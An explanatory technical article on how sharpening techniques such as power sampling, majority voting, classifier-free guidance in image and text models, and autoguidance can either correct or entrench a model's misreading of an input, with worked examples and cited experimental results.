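# Sharpening a Model's Existing Interpretation: When It Corrects Errors and When It Entrenches Them

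## What sharpening does to a model's reading of an input

Sharpening changes an AI model's output by strengthening something the model already represents. It moves probability toward answers that the model already rates as likely, or rates as more likely than a second prediction does, and it adds no new evidence about which answer is right. Engineers use it in image generators, language models and image classifiers, often with good results, but it can also strengthen a mistake. *Towards a Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image generation. For the prompt "A chess queen to the right of a chess knight", the model confused the chess piece with royalty, and a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence early on could reinforce the confusion.

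A reading, or interpretation, is what a model takes an input to mean or to contain, such as which of two senses the word "queen" has or what object is in a blurred photograph. An intervention entrenches a wrong reading when it makes that reading more probable, more confident or harder to reverse. It corrects an error when it turns an answer that would have been wrong into a right one. The same intervention can do either, depending largely on confidence-correctness alignment, the degree to which the answers a model favours are the right ones on the inputs in question.

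In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formally define sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher "self-reward", a score of certainty derived from the model alone. They use the phrase "sharpening mechanism" for the idea that the most certain responses are also the best ones, which may or may not hold on a given task. Running a program to see whether it works, or checking a proof by computer, falls outside the definition because the check supplies evidence from outside the model.

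### Probabilities, samples and confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The intermediate values it computes along the way are its activations. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total gives a probability distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in that answer. An image classifier needs only one step, with one logit for each class.

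A system can choose each token by sampling, which draws at random according to the model's probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token. Temperature adjusts how random sampling is by dividing the logits by a number τ before they are turned into probabilities. A τ of 1 changes nothing, a lower τ favours the likelier tokens, and as τ approaches 0 the result becomes greedy decoding. In a majority vote, the system samples several complete responses and returns the most frequent final answer.

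Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With two possible answers, it ranges from 1 bit, when both are equally likely, to 0, when one is certain. Low entropy therefore means a confident prediction. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that puts 99% on the wrong answer has the same entropy as one that puts 99% on the right answer.

### Raising probabilities to a power

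The simplest form of sharpening raises every probability to the same power and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives one reading 0.6 and another 0.4. Cubing these gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing by their sum gives 0.77 and 0.23. A temperature of one third has the same effect. Entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.78 bits. A higher power would push the leading reading's probability closer to 1, but no power above 1 can put the other reading ahead, because the operation preserves their order.

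If the leading reading is right, sharpening raises the chance that a random draw is right from 60% to 77%. If the leading reading is wrong, sharpening lowers that chance from 40% to 23%. Greedy decoding returns the same reading before and after sharpening.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, proved a general version of this. As the power increases, accuracy on a given prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and the log-probability the model assigns to its responses. Accuracy therefore rises when correct responses tend to be more likely than wrong ones, and falls when they tend to be less likely.

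The experiments fit the formula. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 51% right with ordinary sampling and 71% with approximate sampling at a power of 4. The same procedure also made a network with random weights produce outputs it rated as more probable, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

It is less clear how well the model must suit the task beforehand. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the usual samplers do not converge to the power distribution, so they trained models to match it directly. They conclude that faithful sharpening helps only when the base model is already reasonably well aligned with the task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The weaker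 Phi-3.5-mini rose only from 29.1% to 29.2% on GPQA. But it gained 4.7 points on MATH500, nearly as much as the Qwen model, so few comparisons support their conclusion.

They also found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers under this training. Short sequences tend to score higher regardless of content because they have fewer probabilities to multiply, so a model may "favour" an answer only because it is short.

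The leading reading stays in front when the power acts on the readings themselves, but it can lose its lead when the power acts on whole responses and one reading has many possible wordings. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates this with two-token responses built from the tokens a and b. The response ab has a weight of 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa has none, so responses that start with b lead by 0.50 to 0.40. Squaring the weight of each complete response and then adding gives 0.16 for responses that start with a and 0.125 for those that start with b, which puts a ahead. Squaring the first-token totals, as low-temperature sampling does, gives 0.16 for a and 0.25 for b, so b stays ahead.

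If the first token settles the reading, sharpening whole responses has changed that reading. Sharpening favors the reading with one very likely wording over the one with more total probability spread across several wordings. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning because it avoids first steps that look good on average but lead only to unlikely continuations. Whether it helps on a particular input still depends on whether the favored response is correct.

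### Contrast with a reference

Other techniques shift the model's output away from a reference distribution. The reference may come from the same model without the prompt or with a corrupted input, or from a weaker model. A simple score for each answer is p²/q, where p is the model's probability and q is the reference's. After rescaling, an answer gains probability if the model gave it a higher probability than the reference did.

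The score is a special case of a formula often used to describe classifier-free guidance, a technique that compares predictions with and without the prompt. Under this formula, the probability of an output is proportional to pʷ/qʷ⁻¹, where w is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 means no guidance, and a scale of 2 gives p²/q. Wang and colleagues note that the formula does not match the behaviour of image samplers, which apply guidance over many steps. The arithmetic below is for a single choice between two fixed answers.

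Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 0.55 and the right one 0.45.

- The reference gives the wrong answer 0.70 and the right one 0.30. The scores are 0.55²/0.70 = 0.432 and 0.45²/0.30 = 0.675. After rescaling, the right answer has risen from 0.45 to 0.61, and it now leads.
- The reference gives the wrong answer 0.40 and the right one 0.60. The scores are 0.756 and 0.338, and the right answer falls to 0.31.

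Both cases use the same model and formula, and only the reference differs. Confidence doesn't indicate which case has occurred. The wrong answer in the harmful case ends with a confidence of 0.69, which is higher than that of the corrected answer in the other case.

The general condition is easiest to see in log-odds. Let L be the logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer divided by its probability for the wrong one, and let R be the same quantity for the reference. L is positive when the model favours the right answer. The contrast then gives

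new log-odds = L + (w − 1)(L − R).

The right answer gains whenever L is greater than R, meaning that the model gives it a higher probability than the reference does, even if both favor the wrong answer. It wins only if the whole expression is above zero. In the first case L is −0.20 and R is −0.85, so at a scale of 2 the result is +0.45. If the reference had given the right answer 0.42 instead of 0.30, the right answer would have risen only to 0.48 and still lost. A scale of 3 would have raised it to 0.51.

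Contrast can also make a right answer wrong. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the reference gives it 0.70, contrast at a scale of 2 lowers the probability to 0.39. Plain power sharpening cannot do this to a choice between two answers, because multiplying L by the power changes its size without changing its sign.

In an idealised analysis, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*) find that rewarding a model for agreeing with a majority vote has a similar effect. With the reward held fixed, the best policy multiplies the odds of whichever answer already leads by e^(1/β), where β sets the penalty for departing from the starting model.

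### How sharpening can still correct an error

Sharpening doesn't create information. Huang and colleagues give a computational explanation for its gains. A model can easily score a given response, but finding the likeliest of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known. A model may therefore assign a high probability to a correct response that ordinary decoding seldom finds. Sharpening can turn this latent knowledge into a corrected answer in at least three ways.

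To correct an error, the technique needs a reference that makes the same mistake more strongly than the model, as in the first numerical case above, but it doesn't need labels. A reference that is only weaker in general isn't enough, because it may be right where the model is wrong.

Pooling samples helps when single draws are noisy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the only other answer 0.4. A single draw is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over five independent draws is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right about 85% of the time. Voting reduces the sampling noise but doesn't change the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers.

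With the probabilities swapped, the same votes are right 32% and 15% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote converges to the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. Accuracy across a benchmark levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is right. They estimate that the vote settles within a few dozen samples. The chance that at least one sample is right keeps growing after that, but a vote can't pick out a right answer unless it is the most common one.

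**Updates that spill over to other inputs.** A network uses the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, for every input, so training on one problem can change its answer to another. He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model, using the model's own confidence as the reward. They first trained it on 25 problems from MATH500, one at a time. In 22 cases the training only sharpened the initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three the greedy answer flipped, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

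They then picked six problems on which the most confident sample was mostly wrong, and again trained on each one separately. This entrenched the errors on those problems, but the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set.

The result shows that spillover can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often. The two test problems were favourable cases, since they were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, where the model's most confident sample was usually correct even though its greedy answer was not. Another experiment by the same researchers is somewhat more informative. They trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong, and scores still rose on two separate mathematics benchmarks.

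### The techniques compared

Some of these techniques act on a single output, while others change the model's weights, but either approach can sometimes produce the same sharpening. Tomihari and Sato showed that, in the ideal case, reinforcement learning also converges to the power distribution when the reward is the model's own log-probability and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. They also trained a model on samples from its own power distribution, which raised its MATH500 score under ordinary sampling from 51% to 64%.

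*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a similar transfer. Drawing sixteen candidates raised the original model's score by 12.4 points, and a single output from the trained model kept 11.6 points of that gain. Training can make a wrong preference last in the same way, because the procedure does not distinguish it from a right one.

| Technique | What it strengthens | Do the model's weights change? | Does the effect outlast one output? |
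|---|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature and power sampling | Tokens or responses that are already likely | No | No |
| Majority vote | The most frequent final answer | No | No |
| Classifier-free guidance | Whatever the prompt makes more likely | No | No |
| Contrastive decoding | Tokens that the model favours more than a weaker model, or more than it does with a corrupted input | No | No |
| Self-training | The model's own labels, which it then learns from as if they were true (pseudo-labels) | Yes | Yes |
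| Entropy minimization on test inputs | The predictions that already lead | Yes | Yes, unless the operator resets the weights |
| Reinforcement learning from agreement or confidence | Majority answers or high-confidence responses | Yes | Yes |
| Activation steering from the model's own state | A direction in the model's activations, or a vector added to its input | No | Only if the vector stays in place |

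## Guidance in text-to-image models

Most text-to-image systems make pictures by diffusion. Sampling starts from an image of pure noise, and a neural network, the denoiser, predicts a clean picture from it. The sampler moves the image slightly toward that prediction, which lowers the noise level, and then runs the denoiser again, usually for a few dozen steps. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes how features appear roughly from coarse to fine. The early, noisiest steps therefore largely determine what the picture will show.

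Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

### Deriving the guidance formula

The denoiser's prediction also gives an estimate of the score, which is the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy image rises fastest. Let x be the noisy image and c the prompt. Bayes' rule relates the probability of the prompt given the image to the probability of the image with and without the prompt:

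p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x).

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image (written ∇) removes p(c), which does not depend on x:

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x).

The left side is the direction that makes the image match the prompt better. An older technique, classifier guidance, gets this direction from a separate image classifier. The right side needs only the two scores, and one network can provide both if its developers leave the prompt out of some training examples, typically 10 to 20%.

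To strengthen the prompt, the sampler multiplies this direction by the guidance scale w and adds it to the unconditional score. The same combination applies to the denoiser's predictions:

guided prediction = unconditional + w (conditional − unconditional).

A w of 0 ignores the prompt, and a w of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1, the formula extrapolates. If the network predicts a brightness of 0.5 for some pixel without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a w of 5 gives 1.0.

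Increasing w amplifies the model's own estimate of how the prompt should change the picture. If the model takes "queen" to mean a monarch, the difference between the two predictions points toward a monarch. The formula has no term for what the user meant, so a larger w pushes the image further toward a monarch even if the user meant something else. Language models can use the same formula, which also helps on some prompts and harms on others.

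### Why the samples miss the sharpened distribution

The guided score is the score of p(x) p(c | x)ʷ, which is the pʷ/qʷ⁻¹ formula from the previous section with the unconditional distribution as the reference. Image samplers don't draw from that sharpened distribution. A correct sampler would sharpen the distribution of clean images first and then follow the scores of its noisy versions. Guidance sharpens each noisy version separately, which gives a different result.

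In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) give a simple example with two classes of images that never overlap. Every image in the chosen class has probability 1 of belonging to it, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so sharpening should change nothing. But guided sampling moves toward the edge of the class farthest from the other class. They prove for a one-dimensional case that, as the guidance weight w grows, nearly all samples land in a narrowing strip at that edge, even when the scores are exact.

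Kynkäänniemi and colleagues built a similar toy case with perfect denoisers and a conditional distribution that has two modes. At w = 6, guidance pushed the sampling paths far outside the data early on, and one mode almost disappeared, while ordinary conditional sampling kept both. Guidance can therefore remove a legitimate answer even when the model has made no mistake.

### Three stages of guided sampling

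*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains how a mode disappears. It represents images in general by a single bell curve centred on zero, and the images that fit a prompt by a mixture of narrower bell curves, each a mode with its own centre and weight. In this model, sampling passes through three stages.

The direction shift comes first, at high noise, when the modes blur together and the prompt only pulls images toward the modes' weighted mean. Guidance multiplies that mean by w. Suppose a strong mode sits at +1 with a weight of 0.7 and a weak one at −1 with a weight of 0.3. Their mean is 0.4, so ordinary sampling starts with a mild drift toward the strong side. At a w of 5, the pull is toward 2.0, which is beyond the strong mode. Following this pull also makes the images' numerical values larger. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025),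 in *Angle Domain Guidance*, link the same kind of growth to the oversaturated colours of strongly guided images, and they measured both effects in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

During mode separation, the noise has fallen enough for each mode to attract the paths near it. Jin, Shi and Gu proved for two modes that the weaker one keeps a region from which paths lead to it, and that this region does not depend on w. Guidance at this stage only speeds up each path's movement toward the mode it is already approaching. The loss comes from the earlier drift, which carries most paths out of the weaker mode's region before separation begins.

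In the final stage, concentration, guidance pulls the paths within each mode closer together. Pictures look sharper, but details such as pose and texture vary less.

If the readings of an ambiguous prompt form separate modes and a model gives the intended one a weight of 0.3, ordinary sampling would produce it in roughly three pictures out of ten. On this account, strong early guidance would make it rarer, even though the model represents it well and later steps would have preserved it. Generating more pictures with the same settings would be an inefficient way to get it.

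The experiments tested how varied the pictures were, which is related to whether they showed the right meaning, but neither experiment checked the meaning itself. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance throughout or only in the early steps produced mostly similar layouts with large windows and cool colours. Weak early guidance produced more varied rooms. The test of the last stage used a single prompt. It started from identical noise, added small disturbances midway and compared the final pictures. The mean squared difference between them was 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with constant weak guidance.

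### Foresight Guidance

Foresight Guidance, proposed by Wang and colleagues, uses more computation in the early denoising steps. It is based on the observation that a noisy image that would turn into a mountain without any prompt gives better results for a mountain prompt than other noisy images do. The researchers call a sampling path made of such images a "golden path". On this path, denoising leads to the same picture with or without the prompt.

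To find these points they use fixed-point iteration, which applies an operation repeatedly until its output stops changing. One iteration has two parts:

1. Starting from the current noisy image, the sampler jumps ahead to a lower noise level with guidance switched on.
2. It then runs the process backwards to the original noise level without the prompt.

The returned image is as noisy as before but now carries some of the content that the prompt produced further ahead. After one or more of these round trips, the sampler takes its normal step. In the version that uses 50 network evaluations, the sampler makes five round trips, each spanning an eighth of the process. Four of them take place in the first eighth or at its end, and the fifth starts three eighths of the way through.

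Wang and colleagues show that ordinary guidance fits the same scheme, with one iteration over one short interval at each step. They bound the average squared gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions by

B² (C r²ᴺᐟᴹ + 2L²/M²),

where N is the total number of iterations, M is the number of intervals that share them, and r is a number below 1 that measures how much of the gap survives an iteration. B, C and L are constants. More intervals shrink the second term but leave fewer iterations for each interval, which enlarges the first. With a limited budget, the best M is usually smaller than the number of steps, which favours fewer and longer intervals.

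Foresight Guidance scored much higher than ordinary guidance on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, when both were tested on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open model. Both methods used at most 50 evaluations and took just under seven seconds per image. On DrawBench, a set of about 200 difficult prompts, Foresight Guidance scored 82.81 and ordinary guidance scored 59.02. On 100 prompts that users had written for an image generator, the scores were 98.59 and 82.14. Foresight Guidance scored slightly lower on a separate measure of aesthetic quality on both sets.

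The advantage narrows when ordinary guidance also gets more iterations. At 150 evaluations, ordinary guidance with three iterations per step scored 83.56 on DrawBench and Foresight Guidance scored 88.18. On GenEval, which uses object detectors to check whether pictures follow instructions, their overall scores at that budget were 55.94% and 57.95%. Foresight Guidance followed only 12% of instructions about position, such as placing one object to the right of another. Ordinary guidance followed 14% with a third of the compute, so the extra iterations did not help with these instructions.

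Most of the benefit depends on acting early. Dividing the effort 3:2:1 across the early, middle and late stages gave an ImageReward score of 102.82 on the user-written prompts. Reversing the ratio lowered the score to 93.23.

Wang and colleagues attribute most bad results to weaknesses of the underlying model, such as poor rendering of text, but they describe one failure specific to their method. If the model misinterprets the prompt in the first steps, the intensive early iterations can reinforce the error, and later steps carry it forward. The chess queen is one example. In another, the model gives too much weight to the word "dog" in a long prompt that also lists a woman at a dinner table, a desert, the Eiffel Tower and fireworks.

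The golden-path condition cannot detect this. If the model interprets the chess prompt as a request for royalty, a noisy image that already tends toward a royal portrait will give the same picture with and without the prompt. The two predictions then agree, which satisfies the condition.

The same method corrected other misreadings. For a prompt that mentioned both an evil spirit and a cat, competing methods drew the spirit as a cat, but Foresight Guidance did not. All of these cases, good and bad, are illustrative examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the method reinforces or repairs a wrong reading. The average ImageReward score can rise even if results get worse on a minority of prompts. The researchers suggest adjusting the early strength to how well the model has understood the prompt, but leave this for future work.

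### When the model's estimates are wrong

Guidance also magnifies numerical errors in the two predictions. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *CFG-OEC*, work out by how much. If the conditional prediction is off by a and the unconditional one by b, the guided prediction is off by wa + (1 − w)b. Its squared error is

w²‖a‖² + (1 − w)²‖b‖² + 2w(1 − w)⟨a, b⟩.

The last term depends on how closely the two errors align. When w is above 1 and the errors are similar, this term is negative and offsets part of the other terms. If the errors are identical, the guided prediction is off by exactly a, so guidance adds nothing to the error. Training penalises the size of each error but does not control how they align. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the total squared error was about 0.10 at w = 3 and 1.38 at w = 9.

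A misread word is an unfavourable case under this formula because the unconditional prediction never receives the prompt and so cannot contain the same error. This makes b zero, so the guided error is wa, the misreading multiplied by the full guidance scale.

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any average score error above zero, however small, there is a case in which a sufficiently large w sends almost every sample outside the range of the real data. Strongly guided paths first move outside that range and then return. Mistakes in those remote regions barely affect the average error, because the data seldom reaches them, but they can prevent the path from coming back. Better training offers little protection in this worst case. The w at which failure begins grows roughly with the square root of log log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and reducing ε from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ raises that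 quantity by less than 40%. The result shows that such failures can happen but does not estimate how common they are in real image generators.

In the older technique, which uses a separate classifier, the classifier can assign almost perfect probabilities and still guide generation badly, as Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) show in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. Guidance uses the slope of the classifier's log-probability, and a small, rapid ripple can change the slope a lot while barely changing the probability. For example, a ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 shifts the value by at most 0.001 but the slope by up to 10. They constructed a series of classifiers whose probabilities approach the true ones while the guidance error grows without limit.

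The problem does not arise for classifiers that meet the theorem's smoothness conditions. If such a classifier's average divergence from the true label probabilities is ε², the mean squared error of its guidance is at most on the order of dε, where d is the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting the divergence a hundredfold therefore lowers this bound only tenfold. The theorem does not cover classifier-free guidance, which has no separate classifier, but it shows that a system's ability to recognise a queen in a finished picture is weak evidence that it will guide a noisy one correctly.

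### Guiding only some of the steps

One early remedy was to skip guidance at the steps where it does harm. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues switched it off at high noise levels in their toy case and recovered both modes. Switching it off at low noise levels saved computation but otherwise made little difference.

They then tested real models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. Their main measure was FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. For the largest model, FID was 1.81 with guidance at every step and 1.40, a record at the time, with guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps, all in the middle. With SDXL, they guided half of the steps and could raise w to 16 while keeping varied compositions and more natural colours. When they delayed guidance too long, the pictures became convoluted.

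Jin, Shi and Gu later tested a schedule in which w rises gradually, peaks in the middle and falls again. They compared it with constant guidance and with the fixed middle interval, using ten evaluations per image. (Their ImageReward figures appear to be on a scale a hundred times smaller than the one Wang and colleagues use.)

| Schedule | ImageReward at w = 3 | ImageReward at w = 9 | FID at w = 3 | FID at w = 9 | Diversity at w = 3 | Diversity at w = 9 |
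|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.894 | 0.223 | 28.3 | 39.0 | 1.066 | 1.081 |
| Middle interval only | 0.602 | 0.723 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 1.013 | 1.160 |
| Rising, then falling | 0.859 | 0.932 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 1.092 | 1.223 |

At a high scale, both alternatives were clearly better than constant guidance. At a scale of 3, the middle interval had the worst score on all three measures, so leaving out early guidance worsens results when guidance is already mild.

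This advice seems to conflict with Foresight Guidance, which gains most from the early steps. The difference may be partly that ordinary guidance extrapolates from a single poor estimate in those steps, whereas Foresight Guidance goes further ahead and then returns. On ImageNet with 25 evaluations, Foresight Guidance improved FID from 17.81 to 10.56 and also increased diversity. But greater diversity within a class does not show that the method preserves a less likely reading of an ambiguous prompt, and the queen example suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

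Weakening early guidance protects the intended reading only to a limited extent, because it just keeps the model's odds closer to where they started. If the model gives the right meaning a weight of 0.3, a gentler schedule may keep it near 0.3, but does nothing to raise it above the weight of the wrong meaning.

*CFG-Zero* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes skipping the first step when the model's estimate is poor. The paper studies flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity that moves noise toward an image. In an undertrained model, a velocity of zero, which amounts to skipping the step, was closer to the true first-step velocity than the guided one was.

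The benefit of skipping the first step disappeared with more training. After 80 passes through ImageNet, it improved FID from 13.53 to 12.18. After 160 passes, the two versions scored almost the same, at 2.84 and 2.85, and most of the other measures slightly favoured ordinary guidance. The full method also rescales the unconditional prediction at each step so that it is closer to the conditional one. This method produced small gains on four text-to-image models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, a score for how well the image matches the text rose from 34.60 to 34.68. Skipping the first step addresses inaccuracy from insufficient training, but a well-trained model can still misinterpret a word.

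Yang and colleagues instead try to remove the part of the unconditional error that lines up with the conditional error. In their toy problem, where they knew the true noise, this lowered the total error by 25 to 32% at guidance scales from 3 to 9. The true noise is unknown in a real image generator, so they estimate it from successive predictions. They report better image quality and prompt matching on SDXL and an older Stable Diffusion model, mainly at low scales.

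### Guidance by a weaker version of the same model

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that guidance improves image quality as well as the match to the prompt because the unconditional prediction is worse than the conditional one. The unconditional prediction has to cover every kind of image and usually gets a small share of the training. On one ImageNet model, FID (lower is better) was 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. Pushing away from the unconditional prediction therefore also pushes away from low-quality images.

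Autoguidance keeps the quality gain of ordinary guidance without exaggerating the prompt. Its reference is a smaller, less trained version of the main model, given the same prompt. With a reference that had one sixteenth of the training, the main model's FID fell from 2.56 to 1.34, compared with 2.23 for ordinary guidance and 1.68 for guidance in a middle interval. The images also kept more of their variety.

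The method works only if both models make the same kind of error and the weaker one makes it more strongly. Suppose the main model is off by a and the weaker one by 2a. By the error formula above, the guided prediction is off by wa + (1 − w)2a = (2 − w)a, which is zero when w = 2. If the two errors are unrelated, the cross term averages to zero, and any w above 1 increases the mean squared error.

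In an experiment that closely matches this, Karras and colleagues took a good model with an FID of 2.56 and damaged it either by adding noise to its input or by applying dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network.

- With 10% extra input noise in the main model and 20% in the reference, guidance restored FID from 3.96 to 2.56, at a w of 2.00.
- With 5% dropout in the main model and 10% in the reference, it restored FID from 4.98 to 2.55, at a w of 2.25.
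- With dropout in one model and input noise in the other, guidance gave no improvement at any scale, and the best setting was to turn it off.

Later work has looked for references that take less compute. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes creating one at each step by applying dropout to the main model, on the hypothesis that its errors will be compatible with the main model's. Karras and colleagues had found that artificial damage of this sort did not produce a useful reference for an undamaged model, because dropout is not what limits the undamaged model. Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, found that in diffusion models that generate text, an earlier version of the model works as a reference only if it was saved before the entropy of the model's output rises sharply during training.

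When a model misreads a prompt, autoguidance has one advantage over ordinary guidance, because its weaker reference model also receives the prompt and can make the same mistake, which an unconditional prediction cannot. Contrasting the two models favours the right reading only if the weaker model makes the mistake more often than the main model. Karras and colleagues measured image quality and variety, and did not test whether the weaker model does so on ambiguous prompts. Contrastive decoding with a weaker language model depends on the same condition.

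## Guidance in text generation: which prompts it helps and which it harms

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues applied the guidance formula to language models, using next-token logits in place of the denoiser's predictions. The reference can also come from a "negative prompt" that omits only part of the text, so that guidance strengthens only that part.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this to make chatbots follow their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Their reference left out the system prompt. They also excluded tokens less than a tenth as probable as the most likely token, since the formula can otherwise favour an implausible token only because its probability is even lower in the reference.

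Guidance helped the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most tests. When conversations contained many demonstrations of unrelated tasks, the model followed its system prompt 63.3% of the time without guidance and 78.8% at a scale of 1.6. On instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, its score rose from 66.6% to 77.2% at a scale of 1.9. Guidance made little difference on a set of rule-following games and security scenarios.

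The gains nearly vanished after the researchers fine-tuned the model on good and bad responses to system prompts. Without guidance, the two scores above were now 81.3% and 84.0%, and guidance at scales up to 1.6 added less than two points to either. A lack of room to improve doesn't fully explain this, since the tuned model still failed a third of the handwritten test cases and guidance barely changed that. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for following system prompts.

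### An error that guidance provably corrects

Guidance can correct an error that appears in the predictions both with and without the prompt, provided the error is stronger without it. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in image generators that produce a picture one visual token at a time, as language models do with text. With greedy decoding and no guidance, three of these models drew pictures of nearly a single colour.

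To find the cause, the researchers filled the first fifth of each picture with copies of one token and let the models continue. The models repeated that token in 55 to 75% of the remaining positions with the prompt, and in 52 to 75% without it. Most of a typical photograph is smooth, so repeating the previous token is usually a good guess.

Suppose an orange should begin at the next position on a blue background. With the prompt, the model gives blue a probability of 0.6 and orange 0.4. Without the prompt, it gives blue 0.9 and orange 0.1. Greedy decoding with the prompt but no guidance picks blue. Guidance at a scale of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.2 for blue and 0.8 for orange, so greedy decoding picks orange.

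The researchers proved that guidance corrects this error in a simplified setting, with these assumptions:

- Each image is a row of tokens with one type of background and a single block of one type of feature. The block starts at the same position in every image.
- The prompt is a single token, and each feature has its own prompt token.
- The feature block grows only with the logarithm of the image's length, so it takes up a shrinking share of longer images.
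- There are a fixed number of features, while the number of equally likely backgrounds grows with the length of the image.
- The model is a transformer with one attention layer, trained in two stages. The vectors that represent its tokens and positions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
- Generation starts from a given background token and uses greedy decoding.

For sufficiently long images, the trained model's average loss is close to zero, but without guidance it outputs only background for every combination of feature and background. At some fixed guidance scale, it reproduces every image exactly. The loss can be low even when generation fails because a few wrong predictions barely change the average over a long image, while a single one can stop the feature from starting.

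The proof depends on the prompt pointing to the right feature. Each prompt token has exactly one meaning, so the model cannot confuse a chess queen with a monarch. The theorem shows that guidance can overcome a tendency unrelated to the prompt, but it doesn't cover misinterpretations of the prompt.

### Measuring the chance of success from a partial output

Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions, called masks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every mask, and the system fills in one or more positions anywhere in the text. It normally cannot revise a filled position, so an early mistake stays and influences all later predictions.

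Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, used these models to study how guidance affects individual prompts. Their main quantity is the committor, the probability that a partial output will end in success if decoding continues in a specified way. The term comes from the study of rare events in physics and chemistry. If 18 of 24 completions of a half-finished sentence contain all the required keywords, the estimated committor is 0.75.

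Each partial output has one committor for continuing with guidance and another for continuing without it. The first minus the second is the remaining value of guidance. A negative value means guidance would do harm from that point on.

### When one guided step helps

A single step can lead to several next states. Let pᵢ be the unguided probability of state i and qᵢ its committor when generation continues without guidance. Let dᵢ be the guidance direction, the logit with the prompt minus the logit without it.

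Without guidance, the average committor after the step is the sum of pᵢqᵢ. This equals the committor before the step, because the current chance of success is the average of the chances after each possible outcome, weighted by probability. Individual steps can raise or lower the chance of success, but the average change is zero.

Guidance multiplies each pᵢ by e^((w−1)dᵢ) and rescales, so the average committor becomes

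Σ pᵢ e^((w−1)dᵢ) qᵢ / Σ pᵢ e^((w−1)dᵢ).

The effect of a little guidance is the derivative of this ratio at w = 1. There, the numerator equals the mean of q and grows at a rate equal to the mean of d × q. The denominator equals 1 and grows at a rate equal to the mean of d. The quotient rule then gives mean(d × q) − mean(d) × mean(q), which is the covariance of d and q. For a scale slightly above 1,

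change in the chance of success ≈ (w − 1) Cov(d, q).

Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, and one leads to success 80% of the time and the other 40%, so the current chance of success is 60%. If the guidance direction is +0.5 for the better token and −0.5 for the worse one, the covariance is 0.1. At a scale of 1.2, the formula predicts a rise to 62%, which is almost exactly right. At a scale of 2, it predicts 70%, and the true figure is 69%. If the two directions are swapped, guidance at a scale of 2 lowers the chance to 51%.

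The result has the same form as Tomihari and Sato's formula for power sharpening, in which accuracy changes with the covariance between correctness and log-probability. Here the prompt's influence replaces log-probability.

The covariance is the product of the spread of d, the spread of q and the correlation between them, so guidance can fail to help in three ways.

- There is no tilt. The prompt changes the logits of all the available tokens by the same amount, so rescaling cancels the change and guidance has no effect at any scale.
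- There is no remaining opportunity. Every available token leads to the same chance of success, so it doesn't matter which one guidance favours.
- The direction is misaligned. If d and q are uncorrelated, a small amount of guidance has no effect on average. If the correlation is negative, it lowers the chance of success.

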